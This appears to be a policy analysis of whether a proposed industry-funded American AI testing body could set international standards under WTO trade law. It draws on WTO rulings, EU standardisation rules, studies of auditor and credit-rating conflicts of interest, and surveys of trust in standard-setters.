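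A WTO panel ruled for Peru in May 2002, and the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, upheld the result that September. The Europeans had argued that a standard is international only if it was adopted by consensus. The WTO Appellate Body's *European Communities* (2002) rejected this by comparing two definitions. The ISO/IEC guide on which the TBT Agreement draws requires standards to rest on consensus. The agreement's own definition omits that condition, and a note adds that the agreement also covers documents not based on consensus. The judges concluded that the drafters had left the condition out deliberately. An international standard could therefore create a duty for a country that had been outvoted on it.

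The Europeans also argued that their law was based on the Codex standard, because both reserved the name "sardines" for the same fish. The Appellate Body answered that a regulation must have a very strong and close relationship with the standard it is based on and, at a minimum, cannot contradict it. A government must also take account of every part of the standard relevant to its rule. The European law followed one line of the standard on names but contradicted the next.

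Peru still had to show that the Codex standard could achieve Europe's objectives, which included protecting consumers from confusion. The Europeans said that their consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The panel found no proof of this in most member states. It added that European law had created the expectation in some of them, and warned against letting governments justify a trade barrier by consumer habits that the barrier had produced. The Europeans amended their law in 2003.

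The ruling applied the duty even to a European law older than the TBT Agreement, so a country's existing AI law could conflict with a standard written years later. The ban on contradiction also affects who sets the pass mark. If an American standard with the international label included a threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, a country with a stricter threshold would seem to contradict it. That country could reply that the American threshold was ineffective for the country's more cautious objective, and the United States would have to show otherwise. A body that published tests without pass marks would avoid most of this conflict.

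### The six principles and the American body

The TBT Agreement does not define "international standard" or list the bodies that can write one, whereas the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health does name such bodies. In November 2000 the TBT Committee, on which all WTO members sit, agreed by consensus on six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The principles do not restrict who may pay for a standards body or where it may be incorporated. ISO, for example, is an association under Swiss law. The planned body would not be disqualified by being funded by industry or based in the United States, but it could be by its admission rules and procedures.

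Transparency means publishing a work programme, announcing new projects early, and giving interested parties in every WTO country time to comment on drafts. Under a code attached to the TBT Agreement, standards bodies should allow at least 60 days for comments, or less when an urgent safety problem arises. If the American body revised its tests every quarter, a 60-day comment period would leave about a month for drafting, answering comments and publishing. The body could not release held-out tests for public comment, but it could publish its methods and scoring rules and withhold only the questions, as school examination boards do.

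Openness requires that the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part in policy and every stage of drafting. Hassabis wrote that any organisation could earn the title of frontier lab by building a model that met the criteria. His proposal would let anyone take the tests but gives no one abroad a part in writing them. Full openness would also be awkward for the host state, because China and Russia belong to the WTO and their standards officials would have the same right as Britain's to help draft a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The body might have to write its general standards in an open forum and leave the most sensitive tests to governments, in which case those tests would not count as international standards.

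Impartiality and consensus require that the process not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and that the body try to reconcile conflicting views. Hassabis's plan is weakest on these requirements because the frontier labs, which are the suppliers, would help design the first tests. An independent majority on the board would help, but a majority vote among directors does not amount to seeking agreement among everyone affected. The body could come closer to meeting the requirements by including foreign developers and governments in the drafting groups from the start.

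The American body would probably do best on effectiveness and relevance. Under that principle, standards should respond to regulatory needs and scientific developments in different countries, and should specify performance rather than design where possible. The body's money and expertise should help it keep up with the science. But two of the practices Hassabis wanted the assessments to check are closer to design rules: digital watermarks on AI-generated images, and reasoning in words that people can read. A developer who found another way to identify fake images would fail a watermark rule despite achieving its purpose. The tests would also have to suit other countries, because safeguards that work in English might fail in Korean or Swahili.

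Under the coherence principle, a body should avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies. A joint committee of ISO and IEC had been writing AI standards for years when Hassabis published his proposal. The American body could coordinate with that committee and focus on tests for frontier models, but it would find it hard to defend a rival standard for managing AI risk in companies.

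Under the last principle, international bodies should help developing countries take part, for example through training and technical assistance. Hassabis wanted everyone to have access to the benefits of AI but proposed no help of this kind. Industry money could fix this more easily than any of the other shortcomings, by paying for engineers from Kenya or Bangladesh to attend meetings and for the computing power to run the tests in their own countries.

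### A body that countries joined by invitation

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and Mexican boats catch the fish by circling the dolphins with nets. American law denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way. Mexico, the United States and other countries belonged to the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, which allowed the label if the catch had not killed or seriously injured any dolphins. Mexico argued that this definition was an international standard and that the United States had to use it.

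The panel accepted that the definition was an international standard, partly because the parties could invite any country to join. In 2012 the WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding. The existing parties had to agree by consensus before they invited anyone. An invitation could be a mere formality if it followed automatically whenever a country expressed interest, but Mexico had not shown that it did. The programme was therefore not open to all WTO members, and its definition was not an international standard. (Mexico won the case on a different ground, that the American rules discriminated against its tuna.)

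Under the Appellate Body's general test, an international standard needs the approval of a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Much of this test is easy for new bodies to meet. Standardisation need not be the body's main work, and developing a single standard can be enough. Recognition can come from wide participation, from countries' reliance on the standard, or from the body's compliance with the six principles. Recognition by the participants alone may not be enough, since the duty falls on every WTO member.

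The ruling also gave the six principles more legal weight. The sardines panel had called them a statement of policy preference, but the Appellate Body treated them as an agreement among WTO members that judges could use to interpret the treaty. *Tuna* noted that, together, these changes allow more kinds of body to qualify but lead judges to examine their procedures more closely.

SAFA could pass most of this test within a few years and still fail on membership. If its founding companies chose who could join, it would have the same defect as the dolphin programme, and the American government's arguments against that programme would count against SAFA too. The government told the judges that a body that admits members by invitation is not open. It also objected that countries interested in dolphins as consumers or conservationists could not join a programme designed for fishing nations. A country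 without a frontier lab could make the same complaint about a body designed for frontier labs.

The judges left open two questions that bear on the American plan. The first is whether an international standard must be based on consensus. Under the earlier sardines ruling, a standard in general need not be. The second is whether the public must have access to the text, as the ISO/IEC guide requires. If the public must have access, a held-out test could not qualify by itself, though the published method for using it might.

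A new ruling on either question may be slow to come. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which in December 2019 lost the quorum it needed to hear appeals. Governments have since been able to stall a panel's ruling by appealing it, unless they have agreed to another form of appeal. They now use the label "international standard" mainly as an argument in negotiations and in the TBT Committee. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) found tension in those settings too, because the agreement obliges governments to use international standards but leaves them some choice over which standard to use and how.

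### The dispute over private American standards

Much of that tension is between the United States and the EU, which disagree about whether a private American organisation can write international standards. The usual example is ASTM International, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, which writes standards for products such as steel, fuel and toys. Experts from any country can join as individuals.

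The American position is that whether a standard counts as international depends on how it was developed, regardless of which body developed it. Weiss (2016) argued this from the six principles, which describe how to develop a standard without naming any organisation. ASTM International has made the same case, pointing to its members from 121 WTO countries and its rules that let individuals and governments take part as equals. It wants each industry to choose the standard that suits it best, whatever its source. American officials also dislike ISO's rule of one vote per country, which gives the EU's members 27 votes between them and the United States one.

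The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation recognises only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international standards bodies. The European argument is that a national delegation must first reconcile the views of its own companies, consumers and public authorities. A body of individual members mostly hears from those whose employers can pay for their time. Recognising only a few sources also makes contradictory standards less likely, which is the aim of the coherence principle. The arrangement suits European interests as well, because European countries have many votes in ISO and long practice in coordinating them.

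Trade law partly supports each side. The Appellate Body observed that the TBT Agreement has no list of approved bodies and seems to encourage new ones, which counts against an exclusive list of three. But a body with good procedures must still pass the membership test, and WTO judges have never decided whether a body that admits individuals from everywhere is "open to the relevant bodies" of all WTO members. A national standards institute could send staff to ASTM, but they would take part as ordinary members and would not represent their country.

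Governments have meanwhile used ASTM's work without settling whether it counts as international. In a paper on the EU's policy, ASTM International counted more than 7,700 foreign laws, regulations and codes that cite its standards, and more than 400 references in EU legislation. ASTM has an interest in the count, which does not measure how important each citation is. Still, the count shows that a private American body can win wide acceptance through citations in individual laws and codes, even if its country's largest trading partner refuses to call it international.

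SAFA could not simply reuse ASTM's argument, because ASTM lets outsiders join and vote. A body founded by three companies that control its membership would fail the test that the US government has promoted for two decades.

### Who may write standards for EU law

The EU's system gives private standards a stronger legal effect. An EU product law usually states its essential requirements in general terms, such as that a machine must be safe. The European Commission can then ask a European standards organisation to work out the technical detail. If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard. When a company follows that standard, the law presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The company may choose another method, but must then prove compliance itself. The EU's AI Act uses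 this system.

The Commission may ask only three organisations to draft harmonised standards: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical products, and ETSI for telecommunications. An American body cannot receive such a request, however good its procedures. Secret tests would also be hard to include in a harmonised standard, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2024 case about toy safety that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure.

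Even the three European organisations have had to change how they vote. ETSI's members include companies from outside Europe, and large companies have more votes than small ones. The Commission complained in 2022 that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing whole countries. In response, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) reserved three kinds of decision for the national standards bodies: whether to accept the Commission's request for a standard, whether to start the work items it needs, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard.

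The regulation justifies this by stating that these decisions must reflect the EU's interests, policy objectives and values, and that national bodies are best placed to ensure this. Companies can still draft and comment. National bodies from outside the European Economic Area (EEA) can still attend, but they cannot prevent a decision that the others support. CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied the rule from 9 July 2023 by limiting these votes to EEA members. The British, Swiss and Turkish bodies lost these votes, although they are full members of CEN.

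ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023) that the wider system is protectionist. It mainly objects to the Commission's power to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or unsatisfactory. ITIF argues that the Commission could set an impossible deadline and then use the delay as an excuse to step in, and it calls the two years allowed for the AI Act's standards unworkable. The criticism has some force, since the Commission judges for itself whether a standard is satisfactory. But the power also keeps an industry from blocking a law by failing to write the standards for it.

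By the WTO's test, European standards are not international either, because CEN does not admit members from every country. The EU has chosen to keep control over its own law rather than have its standards count as international. Its system also offers a model for using industry's expertise, in which companies do much of the drafting and bodies that represent countries make the public-interest decisions. SAFA's work could be used this way if ISO or CEN put a SAFA draft through its own procedures. Public purchasing offers a smaller opening, because the Commission can approve technical specifications from private consortia for use in public IT contracts. It has done so for several internet protocols, but this approval does not create a presumption that a product complies with EU law.

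### Goods, services and company practices

A note in the TBT Agreement limits its rules to products and the ways of making them, although the ISO/IEC guide also covers services. A robot or medical scanner that contains an AI model is clearly a product. A model that runs in a Virginia data centre and answers questions from users in Brazil looks more like a service, but WTO judges have not decided how to classify it. A model that users download falls somewhere between a product and a service.

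The General Agreement on Trade in Services, the WTO's main agreement on services, has no equivalent of the duty to use international standards as a basis for regulation. When judges assess a country's technical rules in sectors it has agreed to open, they must take account of international standards that the country already applies. This can help a government that has adopted a standard, but it puts no pressure on one that has refused to.

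South Korea might have to justify its deception test for surgical robots under the TBT Agreement, yet remain free to apply the same test to an online chatbot without basing it on an international standard. Some of the planned standards may also fall outside the Agreement because they concern the conduct of companies. Rules on vetting staff, reporting incidents or accrediting auditors do not describe a product, and only some of them describe how a developer makes one.

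## Experiments and statistics on examiners paid by those they examine

WTO rules do not restrict who may fund a standards body, but a government deciding whether to rely on an American test result would want to know whether industry funding had influenced it. Nobody has run an experiment on this in AI. Economists have compared conduct under different arrangements in pollution auditing, credit rating and a chemical industry safety programme.

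### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of the measurements, which suggests that auditors often skipped them.

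Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left 240 under the old one. They also chose an auditor at random for each of the 233. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

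To measure cheating under the old system, the researchers sent the engineers to a sample of those factories too. The engineers found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%, so roughly 29% of audit readings were false passes. The auditors also favoured numbers just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

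The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories assigned to it at random than at factories that had hired it, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, a modest difference. A few very dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of this, and the difference shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties,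 such as cutting off electricity, mostly for factories far above the limit. SAFA has no regulator behind it that can impose such penalties.

The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this incentive helped, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee does little if auditors can pocket it without taking measurements, and checks are weaker if a reputation for leniency still wins business.

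The same logic would apply to AI auditors. As a made-up example, suppose a developer chooses its own auditor, the business is worth $10 million to the auditor, and failing the developer's model brings a 60% chance of losing that business. Failing the model then costs the auditor $6 million on average. If repeat tests catch one false pass in five, the penalty for a false pass must exceed $30 million to outweigh that loss. If someone else assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, failing the model costs the auditor nothing, and a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter false passes.

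### When borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. American agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its rival S&P followed in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

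Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After borrowers began to pay, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

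The increase in S&P's ratings averaged about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that it cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit. This bias is small for an investor who holds hundreds of bonds. It could matter more in AI, where a little leniency would be enough to pass a model just over the limit.

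*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Agencies that charged borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. Paying borrowers may tell an agency more about their business. If so, the increase in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found would reflect better information.

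This is the best evidence that charging the examined company can be useful, and it checks ratings against what later happened to the borrowers. Better information less naturally explains why ratings rose where fees were higher, although large borrowers may also have had more information to share. Better information and the conflict of interest could both have affected ratings. In AI, a law or contract could give testers the information without the conflict by requiring developers to give them access to unreleased models and training records, whoever paid for the test.

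Even if every rating agency judges honestly, a borrower can gain by choosing the most generous one. According to *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, agencies that already favoured a company were more likely to rate its new bonds, and companies often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. The pattern was strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. Bonds with inflated ratings were also more likely to default. The White House accord lets each AI company hire its own auditor, so companies have the same opportunity to shop for a favourable judgment, and AI is even harder to assess than bonds.

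Long relationships and ownership may also create bias. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had dealt with an agency for longer had better ratings but did not default less often. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied Moody's two large shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5% of it. Moody's was more generous than S&P to companies in which these shareholders had important investments, and the difference grew with the size of the investment. SAFA would therefore still have a problem if its founders' gifts were replaced but the founders still chose its board.

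Charging the users of a test would not remove the conflict of interest either. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants biased their ratings to suit their investor clients, though less when the rated company's own investors were sophisticated. If foreign governments paid for AI tests, they might want results that favoured their own developers.

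### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. In its first decade the programme required no outside checks, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

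King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using toxicity-weighted data on releases of 246 chemicals from 3,606 facilities. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster.

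King and Lenox also measured how much each company improved relative to its sector. Members improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members, when the standard deviation of yearly improvement was about 0.4. This gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies. The data therefore provide no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

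Companies that expected trouble might have been more likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used outside pressures that pushed companies to join but should not otherwise have affected their pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

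The programme had a better result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that it reduced accidents among its members. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI industry body might work well against the theft of a model, which costs its developer money, and less well against harm to people in other countries.

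From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The Gujarat trial offers a possible explanation. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor, so certification may have added another examiner with the same conflict of interest.

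Self-regulation seems to have worked better in American nuclear power. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the industry's own inspection body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. That body twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator's involvement may not be the only reason for the better results. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and often use third parties to check them.

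### Funding and checking an AI body

These studies suggest several ways to make testers' income depend less on their test results, but direct evidence supports only some of them.

| Design | What it would do | Main weakness | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from companies | Let the body open quickly | A donor can stop paying after a bad result | S&P raised ratings where expected fees were higher |
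| Compulsory levy | Keep money coming whatever the results | Whoever sets the rate gains influence | None direct, as the researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central fund |
| Random choice of auditor | Stop developers from shopping for a lenient one | There may be few qualified auditors | Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Repeat tests by a separate team | Expose false passes | Both teams may use the same bad test | Gujarat, as part of a package |
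| Reserve fund | Give the body time to replace a lost payer | The money runs out | None |
| Limit on each payer's share | Make each payer easier to lose | The body needs many payers | Indirect: Moody's favoured companies its large shareholders had invested in |

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three firms could test a frontier model, each would expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon and might hope for other work from it. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this learning takes a lot of time or effort, while Mählmann's results are a reason to limit how long the relationship lasts. A fixed term of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

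The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a test by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment. Two competent teams testing an AI model, however, might honestly disagree about whether it had tried to deceive them, so the body would have to specify its methods closely enough for a second team to repeat them.

Other countries could do some of this checking. Suppose the American body issued 40 passes in a year, and a British or Japanese testing centre repeated eight of the tests, chosen at random. If 12 of the 40 passes were false, about the same proportion as in Gujarat's old system, the centre would have a 96% chance of picking at least one. If four were false, the chance would be 61%. A government could therefore detect widespread leniency at a fifth of the cost of repeating every test, provided its experts had access to the models and the secret questions. Finding no false passes in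 the sample would be much weaker evidence against rare errors, which could still be disastrous.

### When one of three payers leaves

Suppose SAFA costs $150 million a year and its three founders each give $50 million. If SAFA fails one company's new model and that company stops paying, SAFA loses a third of its income, but its budget for new tests could shrink by much more. If SAFA has already committed $90 million to salaries and computing contracts, that budget falls from $60 million to $10 million.

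The other two companies could fill the gap by giving $75 million each. Each would then provide half the budget, and SAFA would have more reason not to offend them. SAFA's staff could foresee this before testing anything, so a company might benefit from the threat without making it.

Now suppose each company owes $50 million a year under a levy fixed for three years, and must pay even if it leaves. A company that leaves after the first year still owes $100 million. SAFA can fail its model without losing income for two years, though the pressure returns when the companies negotiate the next levy.

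A law could make the levy permanent, as Congress did for the American accounting board in 2002. The government could then use the rate to pressure SAFA, which might worry other countries more than pressure from the companies. Charging for each test would give SAFA a reason to please its most frequent customers. Basing the levy on the previous year's revenue would avoid that.

A reserve of $100 million would replace the missing gift for two years, but SAFA would have to save it while all three companies were still paying. A limit on each payer's share of the budget would be hard to meet with so few companies. If nobody could provide more than 20%, the founders could give at most $90 million between them, and SAFA would need $60 million from smaller developers or governments. Losing one founder would then cost SAFA $30 million instead of $50 million.

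### Accuracy and foreign trust

Foreign governments might trust a less accurate body over a more accurate one. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one American chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up Responsible Care, its self-regulatory program. Yet King and Lenox had found no sign that the program's members cut their pollution any faster than other companies. An industry body may therefore protect its members' reputations without doing much for the people its rules are supposed to protect.

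A government could also refuse the results of a scrupulous American tester because it did not want to depend on the United States. The studies of auditors and rating agencies did not examine what foreign officials would accept. They also provide little evidence about who should write the rules, since the auditors in Gujarat measured factories against limits the government had set, whereas SAFA would write the standards and choose who checks compliance.

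## Surveys of trust in standard-setters and counts of who writes standards

Researchers have surveyed the public, political leaders and company engineers about the people who write international rules. The main surveys predate SAFA, and none covered an American body that would test other countries' AI models. But they can help separate the objection that companies would write such a body's rules from the objection that those companies would be American.

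### The public on company rules and American rules

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal could be written by "government authorities" or "technology firms", apply nationally or internationally, and aim to protect people's safety or promote innovation. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

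Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose government rules only slightly more often than company rules, roughly 51.5% of the time versus 48.5%. They preferred international to national rules by a similarly small margin, and both of these smaller preferences varied by country.

| Country | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
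|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

On these results, Germans and Britons would object to SAFA both as a private body and as a national one, while people in Brazil, India and South Africa might object only to its being national. However, the survey did not include rules written by another country's companies as an option, and a Brazilian who chose "technology firms" may not have been thinking of three firms in California.

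People also rated company-written rules above the midpoint of a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Respondents with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs favoured government rules more strongly than others did. Since officials mostly come from this group, they may be warier of company rules than voters are.

In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 37% of adults across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 48% did not. The corresponding figures were 53% and 34% for the European Union, and 27% and 60% for China. Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

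Many people trust a foreign power to regulate AI. In the countries Pew surveyed outside the EU, a median of 48% trusted the EU to do so, not far below the 54% in its member states. Majorities in some countries, including Israel, Nigeria, India and Kenya, also trusted the United States, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Trust in each power was higher among people who liked it in general, so the answers about the United States partly reflect its popularity and could change with its president.

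Many governments are not trusted much more by their own people. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, with figures ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. With trust that low, the Greek government's endorsement would add little credibility to an American standard.

Who controls a global body also affects support for it. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, asked people to judge imaginary versions of the UN that differed in who made its decisions. The survey covered Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to a summary on the website of Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a more democratic UN. People widely supported giving control to bodies that would represent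 citizens more directly, but their answers also depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. SAFA, as planned, would give foreign countries no influence.

### Confidence in a private body in Los Angeles

The closest parallel to SAFA in these surveys is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. It is based in Los Angeles and gets most of its funding from fees paid by the companies that sell those names. Unlike SAFA as planned, it involves businesses, engineers, civil society groups and governments from around the world in its work.

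*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) reports interviews from 2018 and 2019 with 529 people involved in running the internet. The interviewers asked, "How much confidence do you have in the current workings of ICANN overall?", on a scale from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Staff averaged 3.11, board members 3.00, people who took part in making ICANN's policies 2.45, and informed outsiders 2.18. Confidence fell with distance from the organisation, so a survey of SAFA's own participants would probably overstate how much others trusted it.

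Europeans and North Americans dominate ICANN's meetings, but they had less confidence in it, averaging 2.42 and 2.51, than participants from sub-Saharan Africa (2.72) and from East, South and South-East Asia (2.83). Jongen and Scholte had expected the opposite. The differences from both groups were statistically significant for the Asian participants but not for the African ones. Government representatives gave ICANN 2.58, slightly more than business did, although governments have only a secondary role there. A later article, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), found that participants who saw more inequality at ICANN did not consider it less legitimate.

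This may be partly because ICANN has spent heavily since 2012 on helping people from under-represented regions take part. SAFA could do the same with its founders' money. But people who reject ICANN altogether are unlikely to attend its meetings, so interviews with participants miss many of its strongest critics.

In a second survey, Scholte, Lisa Dellmuth, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen questioned 860 leaders outside ICANN, in politics, business, the media, research and civil society. The survey covered Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, as well as international organisations. About half had no opinion on ICANN or did not answer. The rest gave it an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which placed it fifth among 14 global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and the WTO. ICANN, a private American body, evidently earned as much confidence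 as bodies that governments run.

Leaders in the Philippines and South Africa averaged only 1.27 and 1.29, although participants from their regions were among ICANN's strongest supporters. So including some Filipinos in SAFA's committees might win over those who took part without persuading the Philippine government.

Leaders' confidence also tends to exceed the public's. The same four researchers compared leaders' and ordinary citizens' confidence in six intergovernmental bodies, including the UN and the World Health Organization, in five of the countries. Leaders averaged 1.8 and citizens 1.4. Only in the Philippines did citizens have slightly more confidence than leaders. A minister might therefore accept an international AI standard but find it harder to defend to voters at an election.

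These survey answers don't bind any government. Russian leaders who had an opinion rated ICANN 1.91, almost as high as Americans did, although the Kremlin had objected to ICANN for years.

### Why American companies struggled in ISO

Büthe and Mattli argued that American manufacturers had difficulties in ISO and IEC partly because they learned of new standards late. Their survey asked firms at what stage they usually learned that a standard was coming. 83% of European firms, but fewer than 70% of American ones, usually knew by the public enquiry, the last point at which a firm could still change the technical content.

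American firms also made little use of the American National Standards Institute, which represents them at ISO. Only 3.1% often asked it to step in on their behalf, while 16% of European firms often asked their own national body. American and European firms seldom turned to politicians or officials. Büthe and Mattli took this as evidence that government power mattered little, though a government can act without being asked.

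About a third of the companies contacted for the survey replied, roughly twice the usual rate for a business survey. The companies that replied may still have cared more about standards and known more about ISO than those that didn't.

The American firms could not ignore ISO because countries such as India and Brazil increasingly based their regulations on its standards, and manufacturers had to follow them to sell there. Foreign developers might likewise use SAFA's tests because they had to, so a long list of them would be weak evidence that they thought the tests fair.

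### Who sits on the committees

The bodies whose standards governments already use are full of company employees. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards that will support the EU's AI Act. It does not publish a list of its members, and its rules forbid participants from revealing who else attends. The main attempt to count the members is *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

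It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned their work on the committee, then added others from colleagues' posts and conference pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

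The European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57 people. If the total was exactly 200, the true share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who advertised their membership, but consultants might advertise theirs to attract clients. The Commission's response also supports the group's main claim. It acknowledged that industry made up the majority, which it called a feature of technical standards, and said that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws.

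Industry supplied more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch national committees that prepare their countries' positions on AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's reading of the committees' published membership lists. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A study of ISO in 2004 found that industry and consultants made up half of its participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

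Other researchers have counted by country instead of by employer. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, used two decades of annual reports and archived web pages to track who holds the leading posts on ISO and IEC committees. China's posts at ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, but members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84%, and other countries besides China held 4.5%.

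The centre compared these shares with countries' output of patents and of scientific and engineering articles. On both measures, European countries held more posts than their output would suggest, while China and the United States held fewer. Japan and South Korea had fewer posts than their patents would suggest but more than their articles would. India ranked third for articles in 2022 but held no leading post at the IEC in 2024. Patents and articles are rough measures of innovation, and China's subsidies may have inflated its figures.

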